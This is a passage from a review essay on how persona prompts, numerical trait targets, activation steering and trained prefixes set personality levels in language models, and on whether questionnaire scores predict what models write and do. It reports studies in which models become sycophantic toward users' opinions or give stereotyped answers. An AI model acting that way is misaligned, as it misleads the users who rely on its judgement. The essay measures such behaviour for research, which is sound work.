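In *SAC* (Specific Attribute Control), Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the meaning of each level by listing adjectives for every level in the prompt. The method covers 16 traits from an older scheme with narrower categories than the Big Five, and gives each trait an intensity from 1 to 5. For warmth, the adjectives include "mildly warm" at level 1, "friendly" at level 3 and "extremely warm" at level 5. Level 1 therefore means weak warmth rather than coldness, whereas the lowest level in Serapio-García's scheme describes someone who is extremely unfriendly.

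The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with questions such as how often the model cheers people up. Scores on the targeted trait were generally well below the baseline at intensity 1, close to it at intensity 3 and above it at intensity 5. The paper describes this as control along a continuous spectrum. However, the researchers tested only three of the five intensities they defined, so the results show a usable middle setting but not whether scores at intensity 2 would fall between those at 1 and 3.

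The prompt also makes the test easy. It gives the intensity as a number from 1 to 5 and requires an answer from 1 to 5, so a model set to 3 can score 3 by repeating the number. Most baseline averages were between 3 and 4, so repetition alone would put level 3 fairly close to the baseline.

Chittem and colleagues also measured the 15 traits they hadn't targeted, and found that related ones moved too:

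| Trait raised | Traits that rose | Traits that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | – | reserve, distrust |
| Gregariousness | – | introversion, reserve |
| Dutifulness | orderliness | – |
| Distrust | anxiety, reserve | – |
| Emotional stability | – | anxiety |

These pairings match human psychology, and the researchers infer that the models have internalised a coherent structure of personality. A simpler explanation is that the prompt led the models to produce plausible connections, because the researchers told them that adjusting one trait may affect others and then asked about a second trait at the chosen intensity of the first. The researchers also selected the traits that moved most for each target, so they would have found some even if most of the movement was noise. Some movement in other traits is realistic, since traits are correlated in people, and a better test would compare the size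 of each side effect with the human correlation.

### Numerical targets

Prompts can specify trait levels more finely with numbers than with adjectives. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) uses a method called Big5-Scaler, in which each prompt describes people who score high on a trait and then assigns the model a score, such as 70 out of 100. The short version has one description for each of the Big Five traits, and the longer version has descriptions of 30 facets.

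Cho and Cheong raised the target level of one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10, held the other four at 50, and gave the models the BFI and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. For Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, the short prompt produced correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between target and score. Llama 3 8B was much less dependable, and its openness score on the longer questionnaire correlated at −0.24 with the target.

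They then created 50 personas with random levels of all five traits and measured the error on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, a model that ignores the prompt and always scores 50 has an error of 100/√12, or 28.9, if the targets are spread evenly over the scale.

| Model | Lowest average error | Highest average error |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Mistral | 25.4 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.6 | 32.6 |

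Each range covers 12 combinations of prompt version and numerical scale. Llama 3 8B never beats the constant score of 50, and Phi-4 beats it modestly at best. Scores can follow the order of the targets and still be far from them. With the longer prompt and targets out of 100, Phi-4's correlations were between 0.82 and 0.98, but its average error was 32.2. The error can exceed 28.9 because scores can be too extreme, or too high or low on average. Some of the gap between the correlations and the error may also come from setting five traits at once, since the correlations come from prompts that moved only one trait away from the middle.

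More detail in the prompt didn't reliably help. Phi-4 did best with the short descriptions, and asking for 7 out of 10 gave a smaller average error than asking for 70 out of 100 (20.9 against 26.9). These models apparently made little use of the finer scale.

### Directions inside the model

Another approach leaves the wording alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. They then prompted the model with each character's self-description and recorded its activations. For each trait and each layer of the model, they fitted a straight-line equation:

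s = w · a + b

Here s is the character's trait score, a is a long list of activations averaged over characters with that score, and w gives the direction in which activations change as the trait rises. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of that direction to its activations:

h ← h + αr

The vector r is the trait direction, and the strength α can take any value, so this method should suit intermediate levels. The model produced gibberish when α was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

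In the main test, the model had to pick the five statements that fitted it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. The most reliable direction moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted as α increased, but in unevenly spaced steps. Some steps were inevitable because five picks allow only six possible results, but the uneven spacing means that doubling α doesn't double the change in the trait. Five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that the researchers had used to find the direction.

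When the prompt also contained a description of an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Frising and Balcells also found little change in open-ended answers, though they only inspected examples and acknowledge that personality may be subtle there. Steering therefore isn't a way to adjust the level of a trait in a model that already has a persona prompt.

### FATE-5 and the cost in natural dialogue

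The most accurate results come from training. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, published in October 2026, replaced the written persona with 64 learned vectors that enter the model before the user's text. A small network converts any five trait scores from 0 to 100 into these vectors. The researchers trained it in two ways while the language model itself stayed fixed:

- **Dialogue:** the network learned from about 46,000 conversational replies labelled with trait scores. About 30,000 represented a high or low level of a single trait, and 16,000 came from Reddit users with known scores on all five.
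- **Questionnaires:** the network learned to make the model answer BFI and IPIP-NEO-120 items as a person with the target scores should.

A later stage trained an add-on to the language model to prefer replies that another model had rated as natural and close to the target personality.

The researchers measured the results with two questionnaires they had kept out of training, the ten-item TIPI and the BFI-2. They calculated correlations by varying one trait at a time and calculated errors from 25 random profiles. "Rigid" means the model had to reply with a single digit, and "natural" means the question was phrased conversationally. The comparison method is Big5-Scaler.

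| Model | Method | Correlation, rigid | Correlation, natural | Error (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Big5-Scaler | 0.78 | 0.93 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | FATE-5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Big5-Scaler | 0.92 | 0.86 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FATE-5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 8.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Big5-Scaler | 0.94 | 0.65 | 25.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | FATE-5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 12.4 |

FATE-5 had roughly half the error of the numerical prompt. On a five-point scale, its errors were 0.36 to 0.50 points. Three other methods that alter the model's internal computations had errors between 26.8 and 39.8, which is at best slightly better than always scoring 50, and sometimes worse.

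This comparison probably favors FATE-5, because it was the only method trained to turn target scores into questionnaire answers, which was the task being tested. FATE-5 had not been trained on the test questionnaires, but one of them, the BFI-2, is an extension of the BFI, which was in the training set. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the questionnaire training by giving it to the other methods, or by measuring FATE-5's questionnaire error without it.

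The training answers also have only five levels. Cho and colleagues converted each target to the five-point scale and rounded it, so targets of 2.6 and 3.4 both became an answer of 3. If the targets were evenly spread, a model that reproduced these rounded answers perfectly would have an error of 7.2 on the 0–100 scale and a correlation of about 0.97 with the targets. FATE-5's results are near those values. They show a real middle level, and probably about five distinct levels, but they aren't strong evidence of smooth control between those levels.

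The benefit of questionnaire training carried over to conversation. The researchers had two copies of a model with different random profiles talk for ten turns, then asked judges which speaker had more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. For Llama 3 8B, model judges were right 75.3% of the time with the full method and 51.3% of the time without questionnaire training.

The conversations also sounded less natural as the traits became stronger. The table shows human judgements for Llama 3 8B, with naturalness rated from 0 to 100.

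| Method | Correct speaker chosen | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Big5-Scaler | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2% | 53.6 |
| DPG | 69.9% | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Steering vectors add trait directions to the activations, a method similar to Frising and Balcells's. They made traits easy to recognise but badly damaged the dialogue. FATE-5 made traits as easy to recognise and kept the dialogue far more natural, though the plain numerical prompt produced the most natural dialogue. Each method contributed only ten conversations to the human ratings, so differences of five or six points are uncertain. The drop in naturalness under steering is much larger, and it also appeared in model judges' ratings for all three models.

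Training could shift the trade-off between matching the target personality and sounding natural, but not remove it. When Cho and colleagues doubled the weight on matching the personality, the share of cases in which model judges chose the correct speaker rose from 75.3% to 78.7%, but naturalness fell from 43.0 to 32.5. Choosing the more extraverted of two speakers also tests only whether they are ranked correctly. It can't show whether a persona with a target of 60 sounds moderately or extremely extraverted.

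### Matching a human distribution

Poor spacing matters even more when researchers use many personas to represent a population. Suppose they give the invented two-valued model above extraversion targets with a mean of 3.18 and a standard deviation of 0.90, the human figures in Sakai and colleagues' study. If the model's scores change linearly between the nine points, about 59% of the personas will score below 1.5 or above 4.5, compared with about 10% of people in a normally distributed human population. The personas would be in the correct order, but the simulated population would be sharply divided into introverts and extraverts.

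When personas consist of demographic details rather than trait levels, the simulated population tends to be too uniform, which is the opposite error. Song and Hong's September 2026 study of digital skills in South Korea, *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, provides the most detailed evidence. It compared survey answers from 6,245 adults with answers that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave for 1,300 personas, which matched the population on age, education, region and sex. The 14 items asked whether a person could do tasks such as sending a file or scanning for malware, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much").

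Song and Hong used a Rasch model, which places people and items on a common scale. In their version, the probabilities of two neighbouring answers are related by:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ_i − τ_k

Here θ is the person's skill, δ_i is the difficulty of the item, and τ_k is the threshold between answers k−1 and k. The researchers estimated the difficulties and thresholds from the human answers and kept them fixed when they scored the personas. A difference between the two groups' skill scores therefore couldn't come from a change in the measuring scale.

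| Measure | Computer: people | Computer: personas | Mobile: people | Mobile: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Standard deviation of skill | 3.97 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Lowest answer to every item | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

The personas' computer skills varied only 62% as much as people's, and their mobile device skills 73% as much. Most of the missing variation was at the ends, especially the lower end. Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86% gave the lowest answer to every computer item, but no matching persona did. Reliability, measured by alpha, was nearly the same for people and personas, so a researcher who checked only reliability would have missed the problem.

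Song and Hong then tried to restore the low scores. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes and reversing the order of the answers each had almost no effect. Adding facts about each person's devices and internet use raised the share of lowest answers to about 1.3%, which they call partial recovery. Missing information was only part of the problem, because the model also responded too mildly to a relevant fact when it had one. When a persona's description stated that the person hadn't used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest computer answer 17% of the time and the second-lowest 75% of the time. People who reported the same chose the lowest answer 78% of the time.

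This study covers one model and one set of skills, so the exact figures may not apply to personality. Extreme persona prompts clearly can push trait scores to the bottom of the scale. But an ordinary description probably won't always produce a low score, even when it implies one, so personality researchers may need to state the trait level directly.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues found a similar pull towards the middle in a study of personality. They gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4 and versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and asked the models to complete the BFI-2 as the author. The resulting predictions weren't consistently more accurate than those the models made without any posts or those based on general population figures. Longer samples of writing didn't systematically reduce the error either.

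The models were most accurate for people near the middle of a trait. At the low and high ends, they often gave central scores or did well at one end and badly at the other. Accuracy in the middle isn't evidence of control, because a model that gave everybody a 3 would also be most accurate for people who score 3. Checking the error separately for low, middle and high scorers, as Di Cursi and colleagues did, reveals this problem.

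They also replaced the posts with the person's actual Big Five scores. GPT-4 most clearly gave answers consistent with these scores, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. Because the model no longer has to infer personality from writing, this is closer to a test of whether it can follow a numerical target.

Cho and Cheong tried the same kind of imitation with 17 Korean graduate students. Each student completed the IPIP-NEO-120, and the models answered it with a prompt containing that student's scores. The errors were between 1.79 and 1.82, which they compare with about 2.0 for random scores. If these errors are on the usual five-point scale, doing better than random scores is a weak test. A model that always scored 3 would have an error of about 1 for people with the averages and spreads in Sakai and colleagues' human data, so the prompts would have made the imitation much worse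 than no personalisation.

### What calibrated control would require

Random targets are a poor test of whether a method can simulate real people, because they include too many extremes and ignore the correlations between traits. A better test would use complete five-trait profiles from real respondents. It should also use a stricter baseline than a constant score of 50, such as giving everyone the human average on each trait. That would produce an error of about 0.78 points on the five-point scale, or 20 on the 0–100 scale. The numerical prompts in Cho and colleagues' tests had errors of 18 to 25, while FATE-5's were 9 to 12. Both methods' errors were measured on random profiles, so either could do better or worse with real ones.

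Researchers should be able to correct some errors in spacing. In the invented two-valued model, a target of 2 gives a score of 1.4, but a target of about 2.67 would give a score of 2. A researcher could measure the curve of score against target once and use it to adjust every request. This works only if scores keep rising with the target, respond to small changes in it, and stay stable when the prompt is reworded. The curve might also change with the levels of the other four traits, so the researcher would have to measure it with realistic combinations of traits.

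The adjusted personas should then take a questionnaire not used in the training or the adjustment, preferably with different wording and a different answer format. The results should include the average error at each trait level, the spread of scores, and how often the personas chose each answer. These measures would show whether a model had the right average but avoided the ends of the scale, or had the right spread but split people into two groups.

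The distances between levels should also be tested in behaviour. Judges could use the same scale to rate the extraversion of conversations by people who score 2, 3 and 4 and by personas with those targets. If the prompts are calibrated, the persona with a target of 3 should sound about as extraverted as the people who score 3, and neighbouring levels should differ by about as much as they do in people.

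## Whether persona-shifted scores match what models write and do

A company that gives its chatbot an agreeable persona cares about how the chatbot treats customers. A questionnaire score helps the company only if the persona's effect on the score carries over to what the model writes or does. Researchers have looked for this carry-over in the probabilities models assign to prepared answers, in social media posts and conversations, and in tasks that require a choice.

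### Demographic personas and Schwartz values

Song and colleagues tested whether persona-driven shifts in questionnaire value scores carry over to what models generate, using eight demographic labels covering gender, age, politics and education. They put each label in the system prompt of seven models, leaving out Gemma3-4B because it often failed to answer with a persona. For each label, they measured how far a model's scores on the ten Schwartz values moved from its baseline, once with the PVQ and once with generation probabilities, which reflect how likely the model is to generate prepared answers linked to each value. They then compared the shifts with real group differences in the European Social Survey.

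Each shift is a list of ten numbers, one for each value. Cosine similarity measures how closely a model's list a resembles the human list b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In an invented example with three values, older people score 0.2 above average on tradition and 0.1 below average on both hedonism and stimulation. A persona that shifts the model's scores on these values by +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 gets a cosine of 1, even though its shifts are three times as large as the human differences. A persona that shifts them by +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2 gets 0.5. With ten values, the cosine of two unrelated lists is usually within about 0.3 of zero.

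| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Generation probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

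On the PVQ-40, the shifts closely resemble the human differences for age and politics, but barely resemble them for women and graduates. Across the 80 combinations of persona and value, the PVQ-40 score shifted in the human direction 62 times and the PVQ-21 score 55 times. Generation probabilities shifted in the human direction 40 times, as often as chance would predict. The persona labels don't mention any values, so the questionnaire results are good evidence that models have learned how old and young people, or the left and the right, tend to describe themselves.

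Cosine similarity ignores the size of a shift, so the researchers measured that separately by dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the ten baseline scores. This gave 0.20 for people, 0.67 for the personas on the PVQ-40 and 0.71 for the personas on the PVQ-21, which means the personas exaggerated group differences by a factor of three to three and a half. A survey simulated with these personas would make the young and the old look much further apart than they are. The exact factor is uncertain because a model that scores all ten values about the same has a small standard deviation, which makes any shift look large.

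For generation probabilities, the same measure was 0.37, nearly twice the human figure. The personas therefore changed the probabilities the models gave to the prepared answers, but the changes didn't follow human group differences. Song and colleagues call the pattern incoherent. The table suggests, more specifically, that the models made similar shifts for both personas in three of the four pairs. In those pairs, the two cosines are about the same size with opposite signs, such as −0.59 for men and +0.62 for women. Men and women make up almost the whole population, so if men score above the overall average on a value, women score below it, and the two human lists point in opposite directions. A model that made the same shift for both personas would match one list and oppose the other by about the same amount.

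The probabilities may therefore depend much more on whether there is a persona than on which persona it is. For example, any persona might make replies in a more personal style more probable, and the prepared answers differ in style as well as in values. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one, rather than each with the baseline, would cancel any shift they share and show whether they still differ. The questionnaires have the same problem to a lesser degree. On the PVQ-21, the two education personas have cosines of 0.71 and −0.42.

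The lack of human-like shifts in generation probabilities would be stronger evidence with a human benchmark, since these prepared answers might also make differences between groups of real people hard to detect. The method would also miss an older person's values if the model expressed them in its own words.

### Social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether the shifts in scores carried over to text that the models wrote. They gave the 2,250 prompts from their nine-level experiment to the largest model in each of four families and asked for Facebook status updates on topics such as work, family and music. For each prompt, they requested 100 updates from Flan-PaLM 540B and 500 each from Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. They then estimated the Big Five traits expressed in the updates using Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's real status updates.

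The questionnaire scores and the text estimates correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The trait level in the prompt also predicted the text estimates well, with average rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 depending on the model. The weakest individual result was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

A wide range of scores can inflate a correlation, so the models' correlation might be higher than people's only because the models' personas were more extreme. By the formula for extreme groups, the models' scores would have to be 2.2 times as spread out as people's to raise a correlation from 0.38 to 0.67. That seems unlikely, because only 450 of the 2,250 prompts target any one trait, and the trait stays closer to its usual level in the other 1,800.

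Range alone probably doesn't explain the gap, based on a rough check of GPT-4o's extraversion scores. The model's median score was 1.02 at the lowest prompted level and 4.90 at the highest. If the nine levels are evenly spaced, the standard deviation across those 450 prompts is about 1.25. If the other 1,800 scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation for all 2,250 is about 0.72. The human standard deviation on the BFI is 0.90, and 2.2 times that is 1.98, which on a five-point scale would require nearly half the scores to be 1 and nearly half to be 5. The comparison is rough because the people in the earlier research may have varied less than the BFI figure, and the questionnaires differ.

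A more likely explanation is that the researchers asked the models to display the trait. The prompt for the posts contained the same adjectives as the prompt for the questionnaire, and it required each update to "reflect the person's character and description". People rarely write status updates to demonstrate their personality. Using a large sample of text for each prompt also averages out much of the random variation. The high correlation therefore shows that a model can follow the same description in two formats, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model acts when nobody has asked it to show its character.

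Some posts also repeated the prompt more directly than the paper's discussion implies. The researchers mention conservative political views in the low-openness posts as a possible sign of bias in the training data. But the prompt for those posts describes the person as "extremely socially conservative", so the model may only have been following instructions.

Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. The paper is more cautious about its own test, noting that single requests for text give only a partial picture and calling for tasks with several turns of dialogue.

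### Other kinds of writing and conversation

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) compared how consistently personas appear in different kinds of writing. They gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, political views or Big Five traits. Each model answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single open-ended questions, and held short conversations with another model. GPT-4o labelled the persona's characteristics, such as happy or sad, in everything except the surveys. Its labels agreed moderately well with human ones on a sample of 100 (kappa 0.68).

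They measured consistency with entropy:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. H is 0 if every response from a persona sounds happy, 0.47 if 90% sound happy and 10% sad, and 1 if the split is even. The researchers divided neutral responses equally among the labels, so a response with no sign of the persona counts as inconsistent.

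Personas were more consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts than in answers to single questions or in conversations. A second turn of conversation helped slightly by giving the model more room to express the persona. In both of the less consistent settings, models were not significantly more consistent on the characteristics their persona specified than on those it left open. Carry-over was therefore relatively easy to find in the posts that Serapio-García and colleagues collected. It is harder to find when a chatbot answers a user's question, which is the more common use.

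Reusens and colleagues found that political views rarely came up when the question was about music, and a real left-wing person might not mention politics there either, so the lower consistency doesn't mean that the models contradicted their personas. Entropy also doesn't show whether a consistent label matches the persona, since a sad persona that always sounded cheerful would score a perfect 0. The researchers checked this separately and found that models mostly followed the instructions. Antagonistic and unconscientious personas were the main exceptions, perhaps because models tend to present themselves as likeable and responsible in free text as well as on questionnaires.

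Chatbots usually have a job as well as a persona, and *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* separates the effects of the two. GPT-5.2 took part in ten-turn dialogues as a chat partner, an electronics salesperson or a customer. The researchers prompted it to show a high level of one Big Five trait or mentioned no trait, and they asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. They generated 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality GPT-5.2 expressed. The table shows the estimated share of the variation in the English ratings that each part of the prompt explained on its own.

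| Trait rated | Trait in the prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Telling the model to be rational or emotional affected how conscientious or agreeable it sounded far more than telling it to be conscientious or agreeable did. The effects of style and persona also depended on the role. Asking for an emotional style made a conscientious persona sound less conscientious as a chat partner, but not as a salesperson or customer. When the prompt specified no style, the salesperson role made most personas sound alike, and only the neurotic one stood out.

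These results show that a questionnaire score from a persona prompt with no role is a poor guide to how the same persona will sound when it is selling televisions. They don't show that the personas failed, since people also behave differently at work and among friends. The percentages also depend on the design, because the prompts only raised traits. Comparing high and low agreeableness would probably have given the trait prompt a larger share. The ratings came from another model, and there were no human raters. A second model agreed closely with the ratings on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but only moderately on agreeableness (0.50).

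### An agreeable persona and a self-controlled one

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether personas change models' choices as well as their words. Twelve instruction-tuned models filled in the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. They answered once with ordinary system prompts and again with either an agreeable or a self-regulated persona.

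The researchers expected the agreeable persona to make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to go along with a user's opinion. To test this, they gave each model a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then presented it again with a user's opposing view and checked whether the model changed its answer. They expected the self-regulated persona to take fewer risks in the Columbia Card Task, where a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning points for good cards and losing points for bad ones.

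The analysis asked how well each score reveals whether the model had a persona:

log [P(persona) / P(no persona)] = β₀ + βx + controls

Here x is a questionnaire score or a measure of behaviour, in standard deviations. For one version of the agreeable persona, β was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness, so an increase of one standard deviation in that score multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, so the same increase multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

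| Persona and measure | β across three ways of writing the persona |
|---|---|
| Agreeable: self-rated agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable: sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated: self-rated self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated: risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

All the effects on questionnaire scores were statistically significant, but none of the effects on risk-taking were, and the result for sycophancy depended on how the researchers wrote the persona. The self-descriptions also didn't shift quite as intended. The self-regulated persona was easier to recognise from self-ratings of conscientiousness than from those of self-regulation, and it was associated with lower agreeableness and openness.

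The result for sycophancy is weaker evidence than the contrast in the table suggests, because the experiment tested only the agreeable end of the trait. GPT-4o, one of the twelve models, already averaged 4.27 for agreeableness in Sakai and colleagues' tests, so it could rise by at most 0.73, or about one human standard deviation. Kocielnik and colleagues note that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20 in people. With a correlation of 0.20, a rise of one standard deviation in agreeableness would change sycophancy by only 0.2 standard deviations, which is easy to miss. A disagreeable persona could lower GPT-4o's agreeableness by about 4.5 standard deviations, which would predict a change in sycophancy of about 0.9 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues used disagreeable personas in their debates, and models with those personas were more likely to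 get their original answer accepted.

### Thirty characters and four tasks

Kocielnik and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, followed this up with 11 models and four tasks. Two were versions of the card game and the sycophancy test. In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions, rated its confidence, and then rated it again on review. The fourth task tested for implicit bias by asking the model to pair names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".

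Their main questionnaire was based on the Theory of Planned Behavior from psychology, which predicts what people do from what they intend to do. In the theory, intentions depend on a person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The questions therefore concern one specific behaviour. For the card game, a question might be whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully, whereas a broad trait question would be whether it is a cautious person.

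The researchers first varied only technical settings and general instructions. Each model answered the questions and did the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones, so that in the second case its earlier answers were not visible during the task. They then repeated the separate-conversation condition with 30 personas that differed in background, occupation and personality. The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour, using answers about attitude for the honesty task and about intention for the other tasks.

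| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped answers when they expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased. The researchers had expected this, because people's stated attitudes and implicit associations can also conflict.

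The characters made the self-reports steadier. Answers from the two kinds of conversation agreed more closely in 75% of the combinations of model and task, and the correlation between them rose by 0.14 on average. But the self-reports didn't match behaviour any better. The link between answers and behaviour weakened for honesty and stayed close to zero for sycophancy. Nine of the 11 models had no reliable positive link in separate conversations without the characters, and none of the nine gained one with them.

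Steadier answers can't help if the behaviour itself doesn't repeat. Under the standard theory of measurement error, the correlation between two measures x and y has a limit:

|r| ≤ √(R_x × R_y)

R_x and R_y are the measures' reliabilities. The agreement between the two kinds of conversation before the characters were added gives rough estimates of them.

| Task | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behaviour | Approximate limit | Observed in separate conversations |
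|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.71 | −0.66 |

The observed correlations for honesty and implicit bias are close to the limit, so the questionnaire answers predict those behaviours nearly as well as they could. For sycophancy, a model that gave in more under certain settings in one conversation was no more likely to do so under the same settings in the other, so no questionnaire could have predicted its behaviour. These limits are approximate because the consistency figures average over 11 quite different models and compare conversations with and without the questionnaire in view.

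The characters were also a weak treatment for these tasks, because the researchers chose them for variety, and a character's job or hobbies may have no bearing on how many cards to turn over. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary character description doesn't make self-reports predictive, but not how a description of a reckless gambler would affect play in the card game.

### Questions about specific behaviours

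Kocielnik and colleagues argue that broad traits are poorly suited to predicting what a model will do in a particular task. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, more than twice the usual maximum for broad traits. Models showed a similar contrast when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Across the three tasks other than implicit bias, answers to task-specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, while the best Big Five trait on each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 tests of a Big Five trait against a behaviour, three were statistically significant, about one fewer than expected by chance, and only one of the three went in the expected direction.

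The size of this advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, when the researchers asked a model to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses in the card game, the model tended to adopt that policy. The questions can therefore influence the behaviour they are supposed to predict when both occur in the same conversation. Second, the comparison put the Big Five at a disadvantage because it varied only technical settings and general instructions, which produced small and unreliable differences in trait scores. The characters made those scores far more reliable, but the main analysis of the characters used only the specific questions.

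Specific questions don't always predict behaviour either. Contreras used a questionnaire to ask chatbots about behaviours such as refusing requests, and the scores barely predicted how people rated those behaviours. The best evidence for specific questions comes from the honesty task, where the answers still predicted behaviour in separate conversations. A developer who knows which behaviour matters could write questions about it, but would need to check the answers against the behaviour in separate conversations. If that check is easy, the developer may not need the questionnaire.

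### Style, self-description and choices

Personas may readily change how a model describes itself and how it writes but have less effect on what it chooses, which would explain many of these results. The two studies of choices above and the social media posts fit this account. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* cites a similar contrast from earlier research, in which personas had only a limited effect on how models labelled other people's texts but explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers about themselves.

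Extreme personas provide the clearest evidence that persona prompts can change the choices models make, including how they answer test questions and whether they back down under pressure. The low-conscientiousness persona that Fitz and colleagues tested sharply lowered benchmark scores, and models using it admitted mistakes when challenged far more often than those using the high-conscientiousness persona.

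*Measure what Matters* (2025) found that personas affected models' choices more than their self-descriptions. The study compared models with and without personas on a questionnaire and in written dilemmas, using HEXACO, a six-trait scheme that adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. For honesty-humility, the model without a persona differed from the average persona by 1.85 standard deviations in the dilemmas but by only 0.47 on the questionnaire. The researchers treat the dilemma answers as behaviour, though responding to a hypothetical situation is more like filling in a questionnaire than playing the card game is. The result still shows that self-descriptions aren't always what a persona changes most easily.

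Two findings about writing also fit the account poorly. If personas changed style wherever a model writes, they should have been easy to recognise in conversation, but Reusens and colleagues found them less consistent there than in essays. Song and colleagues measured generation probabilities, which also concern written answers, and found that the demographic personas didn't shift them in human-like directions.

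More of the evidence fits the view that a persona has a predictable effect when the task makes it obvious what the described person would do differently. It is obvious how a young and an old respondent would differ on a PVQ item about following customs. A request for posts that reflect a person's character invites the model to show the trait, and "extremely careless" has a clear implication for a test question. The difference is usually not obvious in prepared answers to a letter about a family quarrel. A question about music doesn't invite the model to show the trait, and a character's occupation has almost no implication for a card game. On this view, how directly the prompt bears on the task matters more than whether the model is producing words or making choices.

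The agreeable persona fits this account poorly, because agreeing with a user seems an obvious thing for an agreeable person to do. The result may be weak because agreeableness had little room to rise, and an experiment with disagreeable personas on the same dilemmas would test that directly. The studies also differ in the strength of their personas as well as in their tasks. The benchmark study used extreme trait descriptions, while the study with 30 characters used ordinary ones. None of the studies tested the same personas at several strengths on a questionnaire, a writing task and a choice task, so they can't separate the effect of a strong persona from that of a suitable task.

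*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) traces a trait from its internal representation in a model to the model's responses in particular situations, and then to its social behaviour. If changing a single representation changed both the questionnaire score and the behaviour, the two would share a cause inside the model, in addition to both being shaped by the same prompt.
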